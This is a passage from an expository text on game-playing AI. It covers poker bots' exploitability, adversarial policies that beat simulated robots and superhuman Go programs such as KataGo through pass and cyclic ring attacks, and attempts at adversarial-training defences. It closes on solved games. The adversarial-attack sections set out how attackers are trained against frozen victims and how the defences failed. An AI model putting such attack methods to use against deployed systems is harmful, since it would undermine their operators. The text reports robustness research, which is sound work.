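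Even the lowest figure, 135 mbb, is more than two and a half times the 50 mbb that a strong professional aims to win. But Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to be able to win this much without knowing the program's complete policy beforehand.

### When a finer abstraction gives a worse policy

Developers made most of these programs by solving an abstract game that groups similar hands together. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a finer abstraction, closer to the real game, can produce a more exploitable policy. Developers had assumed it would produce a less exploitable one.

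They used Leduc hold'em, a game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player receives one private card, and there is a round of betting before and after the dealer reveals a public card. In the abstract games below, players could tell some or all of the private cards apart, but knew only whether the public card matched their own. The figures are for the first player's policy in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

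| What both players know about their private card | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 755.8 |
| Whether it is a jack | 440.6 |
| Whether it is a king | 272.2 |
| Exactly which card it is | 359.9 |

Letting both players tell a jack from a queen raised the exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. An abstract game can have several equilibria, but Waugh and colleagues found that even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game was exploitable for 357.7, so the solver's choice of equilibrium explains little of the increase. Adding bet sizes could also raise exploitability. In a no-limit version, a policy from a game where all-in was the only bet was exploitable for 238.0, and adding a pot-sized bet raised this to 373.3.

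They explain the effect with a small game in which one player picks a row and the other a column. The numbers are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B eight times out of nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. If the abstract game contains only columns a and b, any policy that chooses B at least 5/8 of the time is an equilibrium. In the full game, these policies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33. Adding column c to the abstract game leaves a single equilibrium, in which the row player chooses B only 6/11 of the time. In the full game, that policy averages only 3.27 against column d, so it is worse than every equilibrium of the coarser game. This happens because column c gives the row player a reason to choose A more often, while the abstract game still lacks column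 d, which would lower the payoff for doing so.

Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the player's own view never makes its policy more exploitable if the opponent in the abstract game keeps all its options from the full game. But solving a game with even one side unsimplified usually takes too much computation.

They expected such pathologies to be common in larger poker games too. But when Johanson and colleagues later tried four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, larger abstractions gave less exploitable policies in each case.

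They found a different problem when they ran CFR for longer on the same abstract game. Exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the full game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. The policy was adapting to features of the abstraction that the full game doesn't share, much as a network can memorize its training data. In another test, solving a game that paid winners 7% too much gave a slightly less exploitable policy than solving one with the correct payoffs. They suggest that the errors from the payoffs and the abstraction partly cancelled.

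### Cepheus over a lifetime

Cepheus, the University of Alberta's near-solution of limit hold'em, loses 0.000986 big blinds per hand to a best response, according to the encyclopedia article *Cepheus (poker bot)*. This is just under 1 mbb per hand, compared with 135 mbb per hand for the least exploitable program measured in 2011.

Michael Bowling, who led the work, calls a game "essentially solved" if a person could not distinguish the policy from a perfect one with 95% confidence after a lifetime of play. In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), he describes this person as playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and making the best possible reply every time.

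That comes to about 61 million hands. The person would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck could plausibly produce a total that large. The number of hands needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the lead. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that a lead of 10 mbb takes more than a million hands to confirm, so a lead of 1 mbb takes more than 100 million.

Whether the game counts as "essentially solved" therefore depends on how much luck it involves as well as on how well Cepheus plays. Scoring the hands with AIVAT, which removes much of the luck from the results, could confirm the lead sooner.

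### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a simple player that uses the opponent's policy against it. After each of the opponent's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the exact probability of every hand the opponent could hold. It then looks one action ahead and assumes both players will check or call for the rest of the hand.

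The value of a bet, compared with folding, is:

value of betting a = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

- f is the probability that the opponent folds to the bet.
- w is the probability of winning against the hands that don't fold.
- c is the amount the player must pay to call before adding the bet.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the player has no bet to call. Checking to the end would win 40% of the time, so checking is worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of its hands, and the player beats the remaining hands 25% of the time, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5, so the player bets.

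Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 competition, and two earlier versions of Hyperborean. They also tested a program that groups no hands but considers only four actions: folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. The table shows how much local best response won per hand, in mbb, depending on the actions it could take.

| Program | Fold or call only | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
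|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program without hand grouping | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

In its worst result, each of the four competition programs lost more than four times the 750 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand that it would lose by folding every hand. By contrast, matches among the top three programs in 2016 had margins below 24 mbb per hand. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but was less exploitable in this test.

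Most of the loss came from grouping hands. In the second column, local best response used bets that the competition programs nearly always had in their own abstract games, so unfamiliar bet sizes can't explain its winnings. By contrast, the program without hand grouping held up against the four actions in its own abstract game but lost heavily to other bet sizes.

### Why a failed attack certifies nothing

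Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, apart from sampling error in a finite number of hands. A large win proves that the opponent has a serious weakness, but the opponent may have one even if local best response loses, because a better attacker might still win.

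The program without hand grouping shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to it when limited to the four actions. Lisý and Bowling computed an exact best response within the same limits, and it won 90. With more bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403.

One reason the attack can fail is that it is greedy. Against an opponent who always calls, the best response waits until all the cards are out and goes all-in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. When each player starts with 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response wins only 34, because it goes all-in as soon as it is ahead and sometimes falls behind later. Making it wait for the last two rounds raises its winnings to 49. The same restriction increased its winnings against every competition program, in some cases eightfold.

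### Learning a best response

Local best response judges unfinished hands by assuming that both players check or call, a rule that makes no sense in most other games. *Approximate exploitability*, by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, presents a method that learns this judgement instead, by training a network against the frozen opponent with a tree search much like AlphaZero's. The search takes the opponent's moves from its actual policy and, in games with hidden information, samples the opponent's private cards from their exact probabilities.

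The researchers first tried the method on simple policies whose exploitability they could check. The figures below are for limit hold'em, in mbb per hand. They are the sum of the losses in both seats, so always folding loses 1,500 instead of 750.

| Policy | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
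| Random actions | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

The learned method did much better against an opponent that acts at random, where the assumption that both players check or call is badly wrong. Even against this very weak policy, it missed about a tenth of the possible winnings, so its results are also lower bounds.

*Approximate exploitability* reports that the method also exploited strong agents that use search, including some built on AlphaZero. The paper's explanation is that self-play exposes an agent to a particular range of positions, and an opponent can take it outside that range with legal moves.

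Unlike an ordinary opponent, these attackers could query the victim's policy during the search, and they used about 130 TPUs per experiment. The result therefore shows that weaknesses existed, but not that a human player would find them. Later attacks on KataGo also trained against a frozen victim.

### Exact figures in small games

Since 2025, researchers have been able to measure exploitability exactly in larger test games without special hardware. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a library for the five games they used to compare learning methods. The library represents a policy by the probability that the player carries out each sequence of its own actions, given what it has observed. This sequence form is about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree, and the time to find a best response grows in proportion to the number of information sets.

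*NashDreamer* (2026) uses the library to evaluate an agent that learns its own model of the game. The researchers query the trained network at every information set of the real game, then compute an exact best response to the resulting policy. They don't use the agent's learned model for this, because a best response within a faulty model could miss the policy's weaknesses in the real game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* also computes exact best responses in sequence form, to test algorithms that language models wrote.

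The two papers follow different conventions. *NashDreamer* adds up both players' possible gains, a figure called NashConv, while *Modular Discovery* averages them.

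## Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

A learned best response is one kind of adversarial policy, an opponent that researchers train to beat one particular program, called the victim, using only legal moves.

### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, demonstrated the method on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner wins by crossing a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins by stopping it. Gleave and colleagues froze a runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only at the end of each game. The blocker had no access to the runner's network.

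The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers blinded a copy of the runner to the blocker's position by holding that observation fixed.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

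Blinding the runner made it worse against the ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by affecting what the runner sees, not by getting in its way. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent is not enough to confuse the runner.

The attack worked less well in other games. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses at once, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This worked very well against one victim, but ordinary opponents did better than the attacker against the other two. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots. All these robots were well below human ability, so the experiments did not show whether a superhuman program would have similar weaknesses.

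### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They could run its network on any position and see the output, but not the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The attacker played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

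Like DeepMind's learned best response, the attacker uses a tree search that takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy. On KataGo's turns, the search samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. Suppose a trap loses to one reply, to which the network gives a 5% probability, and wins against all others. The attacker's search values the trap at about 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9. An ordinary search would settle on the losing reply for the attacker and value the trap at close to −1.

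This search predicts KataGo's moves from its policy network alone, without simulating KataGo's own search. A more accurate version runs the full search at each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues used it only for comparison.

The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Like KataGo, it also learned to predict the score and the owner of each point, which gave it something to learn from lost games.

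### The pass attack

The first target was the strongest KataGo network available at the time, playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays at about the level of a weak professional without search. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training the attacker took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker secures one corner of the board and scatters stones across the rest. KataGo surrounds most of the board, and an experienced player would consider the scattered stones dead. KataGo then passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. As in the five-by-five example earlier, KataGo gets no points under Tromp-Taylor scoring for the empty area around those stones, while the attacker's corner counts in full, so the attacker wins.

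In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

A little search defeats this attack. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and the attacker could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. Wang and colleagues also tried banning KataGo from passing unless all its remaining legal moves were inside its own provably safe territory. KataGo won every game with this ban.

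### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the ban in place, and it found a different weakness.

The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The simplified position below shows part of a larger board, with X as Black and O as White.

```
   a b c d e f g
7  . O O O O O .
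6  O X X X X X O
5  O X O O O X O
4  O X O O . X O
3  O X O O O X O
2  O X X X X X O
1  . O O O O O .
```

Black's 16 stones form a ring around eight white stones, and more white stones surround the ring. The ring has one liberty left, at e4. If it is White's turn, White plays there and captures all 16 stones. If it is Black's turn, Black plays there, captures the eight stones inside and saves the ring.

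The attacker wins by steering the game towards this kind of position:

1. It places a small group inside an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189 with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

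| KataGo's visits per move | Ban on early passing | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | No | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move throughout. The ban can force KataGo into bad moves in some positions, but the tests without it show that the attack does not depend on a flaw the researchers had added themselves.

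Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move. The estimate combines results from several programs and assumes that the ratings are transitive, but 4,096 visits is far above that threshold. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

More search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten games it had lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move there with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But the attacker learned to set deeper traps after further training against stronger search. In five positions from games the attacker won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

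The cyclic attacker took much more computation to train than the pass attacker. It needed 14% as much computation as training KataGo, mostly because KataGo's searches made the later games slow. An earlier version that needed 7.6% won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Why rings confuse the network

David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online introduction to the research. In each layer of KataGo's network, information moves mostly between neighbouring points. The network could therefore count a large group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes on a count of four to the west.

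Passing a running total of liberties from stone to stone works in a group without loops. In a ring, the total can go all the way around and include the same liberties again, so a group in danger appears to have plenty of them.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, the error disappeared when he edited the board to break the ring but kept the other important features. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The largest differences were concentrated in a few of the 256 channels in one of the network's later layers.

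Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Self-play therefore gave KataGo few chances to correct the error, and when such a ring did arise, the copy it was playing probably misjudged it too.

### A loop from beginners to professionals

The attackers are bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both. The cyclic attacker also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server over a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

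The results therefore form a cycle in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that such cycles become rare among strong players. This cycle includes a superhuman program, though the attacker would rank near the bottom by ordinary measures.

The attacker was at some disadvantage against people, because its search predicted that they would reply as KataGo would. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attacker's strategy did not work well even against some other versions of KataGo.

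### From one program to others, and to people

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic attacker on two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. A novice-level player would normally have almost no chance of winning even one game against either program. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so an attacker trained against either program would probably win more often.

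People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. In other games, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

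Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program based on AlphaZero, on individual positions with rings. All three badly misjudged the positions. This suggests that the weakness comes from something the programs share, such as their training method or type of network.

### What the attacks prove

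The pass attack drew the objection that KataGo loses only because of a scoring convention and would win under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the attack more often than under any other set, and that its network receives the rules as part of its input. They had also switched off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo therefore lost the game it was playing, and its prediction of the result was badly wrong. But the attack is weak evidence of whether KataGo can tell which stones are safe, and it fails when KataGo uses even a modest amount of search.

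The objection does not apply to the cyclic attack. KataGo loses its stones through ordinary captures, so it would lose the game under any of the usual scoring rules.

Other critics focus on the attacker's unusual access. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter attributed the wins largely to a compute-intensive search for an exploit. He compared it to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times before playing him. The post's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and that the score of a match does not depend on where a player's knowledge came from.

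Access to the network clearly mattered for finding the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players used it regularly, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Using it is much easier, as Pelrine showed by beating programs on KGS without access to their networks. A frozen program can lose the same way repeatedly, while a human professional would probably learn from the first such loss.

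A third objection is that any imperfect player must have some losing line, so finding one proves nothing. Wang and colleagues agree that KataGo must have weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. But this alone does not imply that a novice-level player could win almost every game from an empty board. The attack also does not depend on memorizing one sequence of moves. To check that they had not simply trained a better Go player, the researchers looked for a loop in which players beat which, and compared the compute the attacker used for training and search with KataGo's.

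The post's author also disputed the word "superhuman", arguing that it no longer fitted programs that a strong amateur could beat. The word still fits if it means stronger than the best humans in ordinary match play, but the attacks show that such strength implies little about a program's worst-case play. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the results do not establish that self-play programs in other games have equally serious weaknesses.

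### Ordinary play in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start of each game. Shin resigned the first game on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit.

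Shin won with conventional strategy. In the second game, he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. In the third, he concentrated on territory and avoided complex fights. According to The Korea Times, he told reporters that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. One possible reason is that self-play trains a program against strong replies, so it undervalues gambles that a human might answer wrongly.

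Three games are weak evidence about the right handicap. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice at this handicap, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He also said an even game was currently impossible to win, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

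The best human needed a two-stone head start in ordinary play, while Pelrine had given KataGo nine stones and won with the cyclic attack. The comparison is inexact because KataGo has since trained on positions with rings.

A user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reports that Ke Jie, a former world number one who had lost to AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play badly. He reportedly said people had learned the trick from weak programs and won even after giving nine stones, which closely matches the cyclic attack. The post includes no game records, so it is not evidence that the attack still works against current versions of KataGo.

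## Attempts to make Go programs robust

A player who knows about the cyclic attack can easily stop it by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend a Go program: training it on positions with rings, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of network. None withstood a newly trained attacker.

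"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" defines a robust program by three criteria. The program doesn't make losing mistakes that an ordinary player, taking over at that point, would reliably avoid. Training an attacker to beat it takes a lot of computation. It can also correct its own mistakes by searching longer.

### Training on positions with rings

Beginning in December 2022, David Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, to give the program more rings to learn from. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

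The original attacker stopped winning only after several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues continued training this attacker against successive versions of KataGo up to December 2023. By then KataGo had trained on rings for a year, and they estimate it was superhuman with only 64 visits per move. The attacker still won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because KataGo had learned to handle most other shapes.

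In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then returned to the May 2023 attacker and trained it against that network. This version built larger, elongated rings and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

The extra training took 293 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day. KataGo's training had taken an estimated 41,500 GPU-days, so adapting an old attack into a new one took about 0.7% as much compute as training KataGo.

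Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, learned the new attacks by studying the attackers' games. *Positional adversarial training*, the team's collection of annotated games, reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits using the attack with the fixed inner shape. He won by threatening to cut off part of the ring, which would itself have been a valuable capture, while filling the ring's liberties. Using the attack with the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

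### A gift of two stones

The researchers also trained an attacker from an early version of the original one, which had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. It found a different weakness and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker places stones in KataGo's territory that are dead under correct play.
2. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own for no good reason, and the attacker captures both.
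3. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but this would recreate the position from before the gift, which the rules forbid.
4. The attacker uses the extra time to make its dead group safe.

KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if the recapture were legal. In one annotated game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, then lost the game by making gifts at moves 344 and 366.

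This attack is more fragile than the cyclic one. Its win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits, because it works only when KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find the severe consequences a few moves later. Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed several times at 256 and 512. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

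### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence dealt with known attacks and needed people to collect the positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process and run it until no attacks were left. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim on a mixture of 82% self-play games and 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, until its win rate stops rising.
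2. Freeze the improved victim and train the attacker against it.

With 256 visits, each victim was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained with. Each could also still beat the attackers from earlier rounds, which the researchers attribute to the training data still including the games from all those rounds. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the attackers were very weak players.

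All the attackers in the series used a ring, varying its size, its position and especially the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works against all of them, but each victim had to learn its defence almost from scratch.

The ninth attacker won 42% of its games against the ninth victim at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker from the early version of the original attacker, without access to the earlier victims. It too discovered a cyclic attack, and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. Its training took just under 5% of the computation used to train the victim and the nine attackers the victim had faced in training.

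Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Because finding attacks took so much compute, the researchers had to cut some rounds short. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 won few games, so the next victims may have learned little from them. The defence also made the program slightly worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games against the undefended network.

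### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs known to be vulnerable appear to use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu's explanation of the weakness, that the network counts some of a ring's liberties twice, relied on this local processing.

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can combine information from any of them in every layer. They trained it from random weights on its own self-play games, so it could not have learned the weakness from a convolutional program's games.

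They estimate that the transformer is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page of the team's annotated games, traces the transformer's loss to a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added hand-made positions to its training.

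The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of his new attacks to carry out.

For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The attacker trained against the transformer also beat this network, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

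### How much harder the attacks became

The table gives the attackers' win rates at different amounts of search by the victim. The attackers used 600 visits throughout. Each attacker's training compute includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers it started from.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | | 97% | | 2,223 |
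| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | | 1,865 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | | 65% | 27% | 4,476 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | | 75% | 56% | 3,671 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | | 59% | 42% | 7,337 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | | 1,401 |
| After nine rounds | Second fresh attacker | 91% | 5% | | 2,434 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | | | 78% | 2,632 |

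Training on attacks helped. The undefended 2022 network lost 72% of its games even with 10 million visits, while the defended versions of KataGo lost a smaller share with only 65,536. The attackers that still worked against them at that much search took 1.7 to 3.3 times as much compute to train as the original attacker.

KataGo's own training also grew, however. The cyclic attacker took 10% as much computation as its victim in 2022, 13% in December 2023 and 9% in May 2024, so by this measure KataGo became no harder to attack. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 14% for the original attack used a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

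Tseng and colleagues tested how well extra search corrects the victims' mistakes by comparing each attacker with a copy of the victim that had a fixed amount of search. The victims needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat their own copies, even though the attackers play at a beginner's level.

The two fresh attackers won very few games at 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker's results show that the same victim still had a serious weakness at that search setting. It is also hard to tell when an attacker has stopped improving. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

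### Why the weakness persists

The transformer experiment shows that non-convolutional networks can also have the weakness. It does not completely rule out Wu's explanation of the error, because a transformer could also learn to count liberties by passing totals between neighbouring stones.

The transformer had only 16 layers, but this was probably not the main reason it was vulnerable. A network with too few layers might be unable to follow a ring all the way round, but this should matter much less on small boards, where rings have less room, and the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers would probably not help, though a much deeper network might.

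The clearest evidence that the problem is the ring itself comes from a position researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The transformer had therefore failed to learn how to judge a ring, although this test does not show which calculation goes wrong inside the network.

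More search can compensate for the network's error. With 2,048 visits, the transformer lowered its estimate of White's chance of winning in the original position to 6.5%. But the decisive mistake in a cyclic attack can come many moves before the capture, so the search may not look far enough ahead to find the trap. Limited search explains why the program fails to catch the network's error but doesn't explain the error itself.

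In a test against victims with 512 visits, the gift attacker and the two fresh attackers won between 13% and 29% of games without searching, so the attackers' wins are not solely due to searching more than their victims.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program trained only against opponents that play the same way and share its weaknesses may learn a way of evaluating groups that works in nearly all its games but fails badly on rings. This explanation fits the evidence, but no experiment tested it directly, because every victim learned mainly from self-play. The cause could also be a more general limitation of neural networks.

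One way to test the self-play explanation would be to train a Go program against a varied population, for example with response oracles, and see whether it discovers the cyclic attack and learns to defend against it. The researchers suggest such training as a possible defence, along with generating attacks with less compute and building programs that keep learning while under attack.

### KataGo in 2026

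KataGo is switching to transformers. KataGo's training website announced the first official release to support them on 29 July 2026 and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August. KaTrain, a program for studying Go, now comes with KataGo 1.18.1.

The change of network alone is unlikely to remove the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's network that combined convolutional and transformer layers. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

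KataGo's new networks have an advantage over the experimental transformer because they join a training run that has included ring positions since 2022. The attacks described here targeted older and mostly smaller networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the current ones. If the pattern of 2022 to 2024 has continued, the old attackers would now win few games, but a newly trained attacker could probably still find a ring that KataGo misjudges.

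## Checking learned play against solved games

In a solved game, researchers can compare a program's moves directly with the correct ones. Nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions, so researchers had to train adversarial programs to find KataGo's mistakes.

Game theorists distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the result of perfect play from the starting position, but may not show how to achieve it. A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves this result against any opponent. Cepheus comes close to a weak solution of limit hold'em. A strong solution gives the result and a best move for every legally reachable position, including those that arise only after mistakes.

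The game of Chomp has a simple ultra-weak solution. Two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever eats the bottom-left square loses. The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. If opening with only the top-right square were a mistake, the second player would have a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position, because every opening move removes the top-right square. The solution is ultra-weak because it proves that a winning opening exists without identifying it.

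### Working backwards from the end

The usual way to solve a game strongly is retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the final positions, as in the four-counter game earlier. Suppose the players now start with ten counters and take one, three or four at a time. Whoever takes the last counter still wins, so an empty pile is lost for the player to move. A program can label the other positions by repeating two rules:

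- A position is won if at least one move leads to a lost position.
- A position is lost if every move leads to a won position.

| Moves until the end | Counters left | Label for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Lost |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4 | Won |
| 2 | 2 | Lost |
| 3 | 5, 6 | Won |
| 4 | 7 | Lost |
| 5 | 8, 10 | Won |
| 6 | 9 | Lost |

With seven counters, for example, a player must leave six, four or three, and the opponent can win from any of these. The first player should therefore open by taking three. The left-hand column is based on the winner finishing as fast as possible and the loser holding out as long as possible.

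In chess, pieces can return to earlier squares, so the process may leave some positions unlabeled. These are draws, because neither side can force a win from them. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first. They also need the tables for every piece that a pawn could become, so they start with endgames without pawns and add pawns one at a time.

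### Connect Four, checkers and Othello

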